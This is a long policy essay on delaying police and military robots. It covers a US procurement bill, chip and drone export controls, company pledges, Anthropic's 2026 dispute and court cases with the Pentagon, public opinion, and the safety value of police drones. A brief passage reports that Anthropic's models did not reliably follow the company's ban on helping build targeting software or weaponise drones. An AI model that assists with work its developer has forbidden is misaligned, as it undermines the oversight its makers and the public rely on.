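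The House text of U.S. Congress' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) covers ground robots, including humanoids, made by companies that are based in an adversary country (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) or under its government's influence. Federal agencies could not buy these robots once the bill became law. A year later, they would also have to stop operating the ones they had, including those contractors run for them, and nobody could use federal grant money to buy or operate such robots. City police forces often pay for equipment with federal grants, so the grant rule could slow their purchases too, although they could still buy a Chinese robot with their own money.

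The exemptions cover the Departments of State, Homeland Security, Defense and Justice, the last three of which are the ones a president would be most likely to use against opponents at home. The head of any of these departments could buy or operate a Chinese robot in the national interest if its only purpose was a listed one, such as counter-terrorism, a "protective mission" or a federal criminal investigation. They could also do so if the robot had been modified so that it no longer exchanged data with its maker and posed no cybersecurity risk. These exemptions make sense if the worry is Chinese spying. But a robot cut off from its maker would still obey a president, and an administration could describe a line of robots around the Capitol as a protective mission.

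The Senate version was still in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first. A similar measure has advanced further in the defence bill, which is still unsettled. The House version, passed on 22 July, would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoid robots linked to foreign adversaries, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. It would also have the Pentagon start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026).

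A nationwide ban would delay robotic enforcement more than a ban on federal purchases, because it would also keep cheap Chinese humanoids out of warehouses and care homes. In the earlier example of an overhang, a president could convert 50,000 civilian machines. If the ban halved the civilian fleet for a few years, it would halve that number too. American manufacturers might later fill the gap with machines that the government could convert more easily, because it could order the companies to help.

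### Chip controls as a brake on repression

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This could slow Chinese police robots, because developers need thousands of powerful chips in data centres to train a robot's control software, and every robot needs a smaller chip on board to run it. *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, notes that Chinese companies are early leaders in humanoids even though they struggle to find advanced chips at home. FDD also wants the United States to work with Japan, Germany and South Korea to control exports of the fine sensors that humanoids need for delicate movements.

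Amodei hopes that chip controls could hold autocracies back for a few years, but he is mostly talking about powerful AI in general. The effect on repression is probably smaller. Trained software costs almost nothing to copy to another robot, so a shortage of data-centre chips delays the first capable police robot much more than the ten-thousandth. Face recognition and camera networks also run on fairly ordinary chips. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, because of its part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue nevertheless rose from about 58 billion yuan that year to about 81 billion in 2021.

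Critics object that the controls push China to build its own chip supply, which would end the United States' influence. Some evidence supports this. Less than a year after the 2022 controls, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and in 2024 the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. But China had made chip independence a national goal by 2015, so the controls can at most have sped up an existing plan. Chip-making machines are also much harder to copy than drones, so the controls could slow China for several years even if they strengthen its resolve. However, the Trump administration weakened them in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the previous rules allowed.

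If export restrictions delayed police and military robots in China, it is unclear who would use the time to build safeguards, because the Chinese Communist Party controls the courts and the legislature. The delay would mainly preserve the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders, which is a weak check. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him and sent the troops anyway.

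### What happened in the market for armed drones

Armed drones are the best available test of whether an export restriction keeps a weapon from other governments. The United States made the best ones but sold them to few countries for most of the 2010s, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). China and Turkey sold theirs more freely.

Between 2013 and 2018, 11 countries acquired large armed drones for the first time, and all but two bought them from China, according to Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* (2026). Turkey then took over. It supplied six of the 11 countries that followed between 2019 and 2021, and 21 of the 28 new operators in the five years to November 2026. (The group's separate country list counts 24 first-time Turkish customers since the start of 2021.)

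The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington defence research institute, shows the same pattern in the number of sales. From 2018 to September 2023, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made roughly 45 of them (65%), China 18 (26%) and the United States 6 (8%). CNAS blames American adherence to the MTCR for the rise of Turkey and China.

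American restraint also affected which governments got the drones. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a peer-reviewed study of the years 1994 to 2019, found that a country's type of government and threats such as terrorism influenced whether it sought and obtained armed drones. The same researchers wrote in a Foreign Affairs article, reposted by Al Majalla as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, that few of China's customers were democracies. The restriction may therefore have delayed democracies that preferred American drones more than it delayed autocracies willing to buy from China.

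However, the restriction cannot explain all of this. Morocco paid $70 million for 13 TB2s, or about $5.4 million each. Canada agreed to pay $1.8 billion for 11 of the newest MQ-9s, or about $164 million each. The contracts cover different amounts of training, weapons and ground equipment, but many of Turkey's customers could not have afforded American drones even without export restrictions. American sales barely recovered after the United States relaxed its policy in 2020. Of the 247 American drones that Small Wars Journal counts in Africa, only 29 arrived after 2020. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) attributes Turkey's success to drones that are generally cheaper than rival models or perform better.

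Critics of looser exports reject the argument that others will sell if the United States doesn't. Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, argued that the American reinterpretation would let China and Israel sell more powerful drones, setting off a larger arms race. That is possible, but most of China's customers first bought from it before 2020, and Turkey had started to overtake China by then.

### How long refused buyers had to wait

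By early 2015 the United States had turned down Jordan's request for unarmed Predator drones. Jordan acquired six armed Chinese drones in 2016, so the refusal delayed it by roughly a year or two. In early 2021 the Biden administration paused a sale of armed MQ-9 drones to the United Arab Emirates, which already had Chinese drones. By September 2022 the Emirates had also received 20 Turkish TB2 drones.

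The substitutes were sometimes poor. Jordan was unhappy with its Chinese drones and put them up for sale. Iraq received at least four in 2015, but crashes and maintenance problems had left only one working by 2019, according to an American military report cited by Drone Wars UK. An export refusal can therefore leave a country without a useful fleet even after another supplier delivers its first drones.

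Turkey began asking the United States for armed drones around 2010, was refused, and built its own. The army received its first six TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against Kurdish militants by that September. The refusal delayed Turkey by about six years, after which it became the world's largest exporter of armed drones. Other countries have been less successful at building their own. Indonesia cancelled its armed drone in 2022 after at least seven years of work, and India abandoned its own in January 2024 after more than a decade.

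Restrictions on parts have had less effect. ProPublica found Western components in the TB2 drone. Canada stopped exporting the drone's targeting camera in October 2020, after Azerbaijan used TB2s against Armenian forces. Baykar, the drone's maker, switched to a Turkish camera, and six more countries bought the TB2 in 2022.

The spread has slowed since, but probably not because of export rules. Drone Wars UK counts 20 operators at the start of 2021, 43 at the end of 2023 and 54 in November 2026. The group suggests that Baykar may have run short of factory capacity, that most willing buyers may already have drones, and that some buyers may be waiting to see whether cheaper single-use drones are better. At least two countries signed contracts they seem unable to pay for.

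Governments use imported drones at home. By late 2023, 15 countries had carried out drone strikes inside their own borders and 12 had carried them out in other countries. Most of the domestic targets were armed groups, but Albania bought three TB2 drones partly to help its police, and in June 2026 observers spotted them over a region where people were protesting against a luxury resort. The drone market shows how quickly suppliers get round a restriction, but not what happens when a machine replaces the crew, because these drones still need crews.

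### Which governments a restriction could delay

The table applies the drone record to police and military robots. The figures are guesses, because nobody has tested such a restriction on ground robots.

| Government | Delay if only the United States restricts exports | Delay if every major maker does |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | None | Months, where a part comes from abroad |
| A country with a strong engineering industry, as Turkey had | 1–2 years | About 6 years, or more than 10 if its projects fail |
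| A rich country with little robot industry | 1–2 years | Perhaps 10 years, unless it hires foreign engineers |
| A poor country | Almost none, since it would probably buy cheaper robots elsewhere | As long as the restriction lasts |

An American export restriction would probably have less effect on humanoids than it had on drones, because China already leads in making humanoids and the restriction would leave no gap in the market for China to fill. A joint restriction would need China to take part, and exporters would also have to check that civilian robots weren't converted to police or military use. If a government could import 50,000 warehouse humanoids and write its own police software, the restriction could delay it by months instead of years.

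Time is also running out for a joint restriction, because exporters have started to sell the ability to build drones as well as the drones themselves. Baykar has agreed to produce the Akinci jointly with Saudi Arabia, and another Turkish company signed a contract in 2026 for a factory in Kazakhstan. If makers of police robots sign similar deals, their customers will soon no longer need imports. Exporters that sell only finished robots keep some control after the sale, because the buyer needs spare parts, repairs and new software. Iraq's drone fleet shrank greatly in four years because of maintenance problems, so a supplier that objected to a crackdown could weaken the buyer's fleet by cutting off support. But it would have to do so years in advance, since robots that already work would probably keep working through a crisis of a few weeks.

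## Who could impose a delay, and who could undo it

A delay that takes only one vote or signature to start can usually be ended by another, and the people who could make a delay last are the hardest to persuade. San Francisco's supervisors gave police permission to kill with robots in November 2022 and withdrew it a week later. Congress, by contrast, has kept Guantánamo detainees out of the United States since 2011 by renewing a ban every year. The table covers the United States, where most of the proposals come from.

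| Who | What they can do | Which robots | Who can undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | Ban uses by its own police, or refuse purchases | City police robots | A later vote, within weeks; the state legislature, within months |
| State legislature | Make it a crime to arm, sell or use certain robots | State and local police robots, private robots | A later legislature, usually within a year or two; Congress, by overriding state law |
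| Congress | Ban uses, withhold money, cap numbers, restrict exports | All robots, including military ones | A new law, in months or years; the president, in a day, if the law has a waiver or an emergency exception |
| President | Tell federal agencies not to buy or use robots; tighten export licences | Military and federal police robots, exports | The same president or the next, in a day |
| Courts | Stop a use that breaks existing law | The robots in the case | A higher court, in days or months; legislators, by changing the law |
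| Robot makers | Refuse sales, forbid arming by contract, withhold software and parts | Their own products | Managers or a new owner, in a day; buyers, by changing supplier |
| AI companies | Forbid uses by contract, train models to refuse | Robots and command systems that run on their models | Managers, in a day; buyers, by changing supplier within months |
| Company staff | Refuse work, resign, speak out | Mostly products still in development | Managers, by hiring other people within months |

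State legislatures can often overrule their cities. Since 2021, Florida law has let the governor and cabinet reverse a city's cuts to its police budget. A governor who wanted police robots could ask for a similar law covering cities that refused to buy them.

An act of Congress is the hardest of these limits to repeal, because a president who dislikes it needs majorities in both chambers. It is also hard to pass if the president opposes it, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress overrode Donald Trump's veto of the annual defence bill on 1 January 2021. But his main objections concerned social media companies and the names of military bases, and a bill that limited the president's own power over robots would probably lose more votes from his party.

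A president can sometimes get around a limit without repealing it. In February 2019, after Congress refused most of the money Trump wanted for a border wall, he declared a national emergency so he could take money from military construction projects. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes needed to override him.

The president can also pardon people who break a federal robot ban, so the threat of prison may not deter an officer who expects him to stay in power. He cannot pardon state crimes, so states could still prosecute local police and many employees of private companies, though they can rarely prosecute federal officers.

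### The promise not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies, including China's Unitree, published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans for the robots where possible. The letter set no end date and no penalty for breaking these promises. The companies said they had no objection to existing technology that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, so the letter did not oppose armed machines in general.

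Many manufacturers did not sign, including Ghost Robotics, an American company whose robot dog had appeared at a 2021 trade show with a rifle on its back, and Northrop Grumman, whose subsidiary made the bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman. Companies that did sign cannot easily control a robot after selling it. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's, although Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. These gaps may help explain why Boston Dynamics supported the Massachusetts bill, which would also bind its competitors.

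In 2026 Adam Bry, the chief executive of Skydio, the drone maker whose contract Minneapolis rejected, came out against promises of this kind. He said on a podcast that the company had been wrong to give people the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones. He thought people in a Silicon Valley office could too easily believe they knew best, and EFF quotes him calling bans on such uses "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about the military, but EFF worries that police could benefit from the same attitude, since Skydio supplies some departments with entire fleets.

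Bry has a point that nobody elected drone makers to decide how an army fights. But residents who accept police drones because the manufacturer promises to keep them unarmed have no say if the manufacturer changes its mind.

Public anger can make a company pause work on a product without removing the demand for it. Axon, the maker of the Taser, paused work on Taser drones for schools after a national backlash in 2022. Four years later, EFF reports, a company called Campus Guardian Angel was planning trials in Georgia and Florida schools, using drones designed to crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him.

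### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is a better test of company restraint because the customer was the government. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

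Amodei gave two reasons for refusing to allow autonomous weapons, and sufficiently reliable models would remove only the first. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this work reliably. In March, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), he also repeated his fear that a very small number of people could control a drone army, perhaps 10 million strong. More reliable models would increase that danger.

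On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national security, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

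Within hours, OpenAI, a rival AI company, announced a deal to put its models on classified military networks, according to Ryan's *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026), a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute. OpenAI said that it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon accepted its terms. But the deployment is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether those terms restrain anything. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems.

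Anthropic's refusal probably gained a few months at most. Even while its terms applied, the company had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Ryan notes that the military used Anthropic's tools in its attack on Iran just after Trump ordered agencies to stop using them.

Companies also have trouble making their models follow their own rules. In October Anthropic banned using Claude to build targeting software or weaponise drones, but its models did not reliably follow the ban in tests the following month, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

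There is also a principled case against letting companies decide. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if he intends no sabotage. This worry is serious because a company that could switch off an army's robots would itself hold a dangerous amount of power. But if the president is breaking the law, officials who answer to him are a poor check.

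### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and struck most of them down permanently on 27 August, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

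The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, handled the case under the other law and in April refused to suspend the supply chain label while the case continued. Its judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A president who deployed robots at home during a war could expect similar caution from some judges.

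On 25 September the appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

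This could matter for robots, because the law also covers devices that contain information technology. A manufacturer might be manipulating its police robots, in the majority's sense, if it trained them to refuse unlawful orders or kept the power to change their software remotely. Companies that build in such safeguards could therefore risk losing federal business. A supplier would have a much better defence if Congress required the safeguards.

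On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. A victory would remove the supply chain risk label but would not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Also on 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief said that the company was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

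Anthropic says the Pentagon's security risk label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It could afford this because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small drone maker that depends on government contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

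The administration can also use export controls to put pressure on a company. In June it used them to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them a few weeks later after the two sides agreed on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The stated reason was that people might get around the models' security restrictions, not the dispute over weapons, but a president could use the same power against a company that refused to arm its robots.

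### Employees who refuse

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Forethought suggests that AI researchers go further and individually pledge not to work on certain uses, with boycotts to enforce the pledges. It argues that companies would have to take the pledges seriously because researchers are so hard to replace, as their salaries show.

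Staff can push a company to give up a military contract, as Google's did in 2018. Thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

Staff are also best able to delay a product before it is finished. Once a government has working software on its own computers, the programmers who wrote it may have no way to take it back. Their bargaining power will also shrink if AI takes over more of the programming, much as soldiers would lose theirs if robots could replace them.

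### A government that must restrain itself

The most basic objection to delay is that it needs the consent of the government it is meant to restrain. A president who respects elections will probably obey a limit on robots, but he was unlikely to turn them on parliament anyway. One who wants to stay in power illegally can press his party to repeal the limit, suspend it in an emergency, or order officials to ignore it. The public would then have accepted worse policing or weaker defence in return for protection mainly from leaders who posed little threat.

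Ryan's experience in fragile states supports part of this. He has seen emergency powers outlast emergencies and seemingly durable oversight weaken under sustained political pressure. But he concludes that governments should set up oversight before anyone tests it, which is also an argument for acting early.

One reply is that a public rule can help people resist together even if it does not stop the president, because breaking it warns everyone at once. An officer who would resist only if his colleagues did too has to guess what they think of an order. But if the law plainly forbids armed robots in the capital and some appear there, he can expect his colleagues to recognise the violation too.

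The warning is weaker if the rule is vague or the robots are secret. A president could describe the deployment as counter-terrorism, and half the country might believe him. He could also move in small steps, starting with unarmed robots at federal buildings, so that no single step looked like a coup. A warning helps only if people have time to act on it. Lawmakers in Seoul had more than two hours, but robots already parked near a parliament might leave its members only a few minutes.

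Another reply is that a government cannot immediately use robots it has not bought. This also answers the complaint that a delay binds only cautious leaders, because what they choose not to buy affects what a dangerous successor inherits. Suppose it takes three years to order robots, receive them and train people to use them, and a president serves four. If his predecessors bought none and he lifts the ban on his first day, he will not have a working fleet until his last year, after a midterm election. If they bought the robots but banned their use at home, he could have the fleet on his first day.

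This protection depends on limiting purchases, and a president could get around the limit with robots bought for foreign wars or converted from civilian use. A president who won a second term would also have time to wait.

Forethought replies, more hopefully, that the opposition sometimes controls Congress and then has a reason to limit the president. It also mentions the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which followed a Senate investigation of abuses by the intelligence agencies. But by 1978 one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, so the Act is stronger evidence that scandals lead to limits than that divided government does.

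The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is an example of what divided government can do. A Congress controlled by the opposition passed it over Richard Nixon's veto during the Watergate scandal. It generally requires a president to withdraw American forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves. But in 2011 Barack Obama's administration kept bombing Libya after the deadline, partly with drones, arguing that the operation did not count as "hostilities" in part because American forces faced so little danger. A future administration could make a similar argument about robots at home if the law assumed that soldiers would be present. Congress can reduce this risk by naming robots explicitly, but it cannot anticipate every excuse.

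### What the public supports

Legislators are more likely to restrain a president if voters want them to. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults, including 2,012 Americans, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Average agreement was well above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in every country, and the American average was among the highest.

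The survey also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Before each topic, respondents read about the benefits and risks. The proposals differed at random in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, and the preference was similar for all three topics. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, which suggests that limits could attract support from both parties. For policing and warfare, respondents also preferred rules made by governments to those made by companies, so Bry and the America First Policy Institute could cite the survey too.

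None of this shows that voters want to delay police robots. The survey did not cover armed robots, their use against protesters, or what people would give up. Someone who cares about safety might want more police robots if they catch criminals. An Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots in late 2020 and early 2021 found that about six in ten people in 28 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, but it did not cover their use within a country.

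Public support for a limit may also be weakest when the limit matters most. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when they read that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. A president who wanted to lift a ban could similarly argue that robots would protect police officers.

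## What delay would cost in public safety

Police robots already do useful work, and a delay could lead to deaths by stopping that work or holding up better machines. The harm depends on which uses the limit covers.

American police use robots to handle suspected bombs, search buildings, deal with people who have barricaded themselves inside, and fly to emergencies ahead of officers. Some departments have tried patrol robots. Police very rarely use robots to apply force.

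| Use | Ban on arming | Broad procurement limit | Limit on autonomous coercive systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal | Usually allowed | No new robots | Allowed |
| Searching buildings | Allowed | No new robots | Allowed |
| Standoffs | Allowed without weapons | No new robots | Allowed if an officer controls the robot |
| Drones sent ahead of officers | Allowed | No new drones | Allowed |
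| Patrol | Allowed | No new robots | Allowed if the robot cannot threaten or detain people |
| Force | Stopped | No new robots | Allowed if an officer decides on each act |

A ban on arming robots leaves most of these uses alone. Its main side effect is in standoffs, where police sometimes use robots to deliver what Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics* calls chemical devices. The Massachusetts bill counts chemical irritants as weapons, so it would forbid police to use a robot to gas someone out of a house.

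A broad procurement limit does much more damage, since it covers bomb robots as well as riot robots. Police could keep the machines they own but could not replace broken ones. The narrower limit in the last column would allow almost everything police do with robots now, but it would not prevent an overhang.

### Drones sent ahead of officers

The best evidence on any police robot comes from a study of drones that fly to emergency calls in Montgomery County, Maryland. The criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer, ran the study, which the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes as the world's first randomised trial of such drones. Police deployed drones 652 times between December 2025 and April 2026. The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. When police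 sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, the drone's pilot decided that no officer needed to come.

Drones respond faster partly because their pilots listen to emergency calls live and can launch before a dispatcher has processed the call, so almost half the drones arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer. Response times also improved on calls without drones, which suggests that the drones freed officers for other work. But the published times compare drones with patrol cars, and a drone cannot make an arrest, secure a scene or treat a patient, as a defence lawyer quoted by Fernández in *Called 911?* points out.

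Other programmes report similar results, but without a comparison group. Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to calls in 2018, and *Regulating Police Robots* gives its average response time for life-threatening calls as 3.9 minutes for drones and 6.3 minutes for ground units. WTOP News' *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026) reports an average response time of 83 seconds over the first 100 missions in Fairfax County, Virginia. CBS News' *Several Twin Cities police departments considering the use of drones* reports that police in Minnetonka, Minnesota, spend about $260,000 a year on their programme.

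Departments and manufacturers also publish the share of calls that drones handle alone. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports a figure for Cincinnati that an official gave at a session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. A former officer gives one for Pearland, Texas, in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, and Skydio's *Smarter Response, Safer Cities* includes one for Lakewood.

| Programme | Drone arrived first | No officer needed | Source and design |
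|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County | 74%, when police sent both | 19.5% | University of South Carolina, randomised trial |
| Minnetonka | 68% | 18% | CBS News, city figures |
| Cincinnati | Not given | 21% | Police1, department figure |
| Chula Vista | Not given | Nearly 25% | *Regulating Police Robots*, department records |
| Pearland | Not given | 24–25% | FAA, former officer's claim |
| Fairfax County | 71% | Not given | WTOP News, first 100 missions |
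| Lakewood | 80% | 41% | Skydio, manufacturer's figures |

Except for Skydio's, the figures for calls handled without an officer are close to the trial's, so drones probably save police about a fifth of the trips on calls suited to drones. Many of these trips would have been short. In Cincinnati, they include trips to crashes where the cars had already left and to obstructions that someone had already cleared from the road.

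Nobody seems to have shown that these drone programmes reduce injuries or deaths, though there are plausible anecdotes. In Fairfax County, a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow, but a drone that arrived in 57 seconds showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at cars, and the police scaled down their response. In Chula Vista, a drone operator saw that a reported gun was a cigarette lighter. Officers who expect a weapon may shoot someone who doesn't have one, so either flight could have saved a life. But officers often recognise such mistakes without a drone.

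Mourtgos has finished a second study, in a large city, that is meant to cover the use of force. San Francisco's police planned their own trial for May to August 2026, and Coles (2026) registered it in advance in *Trial Phoenix*. For each eligible low-priority call, the pilot would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone. The police would also compare the results with those from a district without drones. Officer safety was a secondary outcome, but serious injuries are rare on low-priority calls, so three months of data would probably reveal little about them. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

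CLJC, a group that urged Berkeley not to buy such drones, argued that evidence from other cities did not support claims about staffing, de-escalation and safety. The Montgomery County trial weakens CLJC's argument about staffing, but not its arguments about de-escalation and safety.

### Standoffs, searches and patrols

The evidence on standoffs consists mostly of individual cases. In March 2024 a man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, fired a rifle at police from a house. State troopers sent in two tracked robots and a robot dog, and he shot and disabled the dog, according to Police Magazine (2024). Officers got tear gas into the house while the other robots distracted him, and he surrendered. The manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, offered to replace the robot dog, but a strict procurement limit might have forbidden a replacement.

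*Regulating Police Robots* notes that in 2016 the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded man. Police have also used robots to deliver pizza during negotiations. None of these robots needed a weapon. The manufacturer Boston Dynamics says in *The role of police robots in barricaded suspect incidents* that its robots help police gather information and protect officers, and it gives examples from police departments.

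Existing data make it hard to go beyond individual examples. Police departments define standoffs differently and often do not report them consistently, so nobody knows how many happen each year. Police are also more likely to send a robot if the person inside has a gun. Simply comparing standoffs with and without robots could therefore make robots look dangerous, because the standoffs with robots would have been worse to begin with.

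The benefit is clearest in bomb disposal, even without a trial, because a bomb that explodes beside a robot would otherwise have exploded beside a technician. Robots offer a similar benefit in searching a building if an armed person is waiting inside. A delay that stopped these uses would put officers at risk and do little to preserve the human check on a ruler, since a bomb robot needs a trained operator.

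The evidence of a public safety benefit is weakest for patrol robots. Knightscope claimed that its wheeled K5 robot reduced crime reports by 46% and increased arrests by 27% in Huntington Park, California. But the city's police chief admitted there were few examples of arrests it had helped with. The K5 had been more useful for investigating vandalism of the robot itself. Independent tests might still find that patrol robots deter crime, but for now, delaying them would sacrifice little measured benefit.

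### What military equipment did for crime

American police have received billions of dollars' worth of surplus weapons and gear from the Pentagon through the 1033 programme since the 1990s. Two economics papers published in 2017 found benefits. One of them, Bove and Gavrilova's *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?* (2017), compared counties with different odds of receiving equipment as national military spending rose and fell. It concluded that the equipment reduced street crime at a reasonable cost, partly through deterrence. The Justice Department used both papers in a brief on giving police more equipment, according to the American Economic Association's *Reconsidering Police Militarization* (2017).

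Later research undermined these findings. In *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021), Gunderson and colleagues showed that the earlier studies used flawed data, and found no evidence in better data that the equipment reduced crime. One problem was that the early studies added up equipment by county. Mummolo explains in *Re-evaluating police militarization* that if crime falls in a city while a suburb in the same county receives armoured vehicles, the vehicles can misleadingly appear to have reduced crime in the city.

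The Obama administration recalled certain weapons and vehicles from police departments, but for arbitrary reasons some departments kept similar equipment. In *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, Kenneth Lowande compared changes in crime in several hundred departments that lost equipment with changes in departments that kept it. He found that losing the equipment had negligible or undetectable effects on violent crime and officer safety. He also traced items through 3.8 million inventory records and found that departments returned or destroyed about one in five weapons within five years, so earlier researchers had often assumed that police still had equipment that was gone.

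These results are a reason not to assume that more capable police equipment saves lives. They do not show that robots are useless, because robots can do things an armoured vehicle can't, such as reach a scene in 83 seconds or enter a house in place of an officer. The bad data also affected studies that claimed the equipment made police more violent, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). Researchers could avoid many of these problems if police kept a public record of each robot and each use from the start.

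### The case for robots that can use force

An officer facing a man who reaches into his jacket may have a second to decide whether to shoot. If the officer waits and the man has a gun, the officer may die. A robot in the same position can wait and need never shoot in self-defence, because if the man shoots it, the police lose only a machine.

Sending a robot first could often make a difference. In a 2015 Washington Post analysis reported by Police Magazine, the person killed had fired shots, brandished a gun or attacked someone in 74% of fatal police shootings. In many of these cases the person in danger was presumably an officer, who could have stayed away if a robot had gone first. But the figure also includes threats to bystanders, and a robot cannot wait if, for example, a man is shooting hostages.

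Supporters also argue that fear and stress impair the judgment of officers on the scene, and that a robot could give a negotiator more time. A robot could also use weaker weapons. *Regulating Police Robots* points out that a Taser is often useless against an armed person because an officer has to get close to use it, but a robot could get close safely.

An unarmed robot provides much of this benefit. It can find the man in the house, show police what he is holding and carry a phone to him while everyone else stays behind cover. A weapon helps mainly when police must stop someone quickly and no officer can safely get near, as police said was the case in Dallas. The self-defence argument does not require autonomy either, since an officer operating a robot from a van is also out of danger. A rule requiring one officer to control each armed robot would therefore keep most of the benefit, and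 that officer could refuse an unlawful order.

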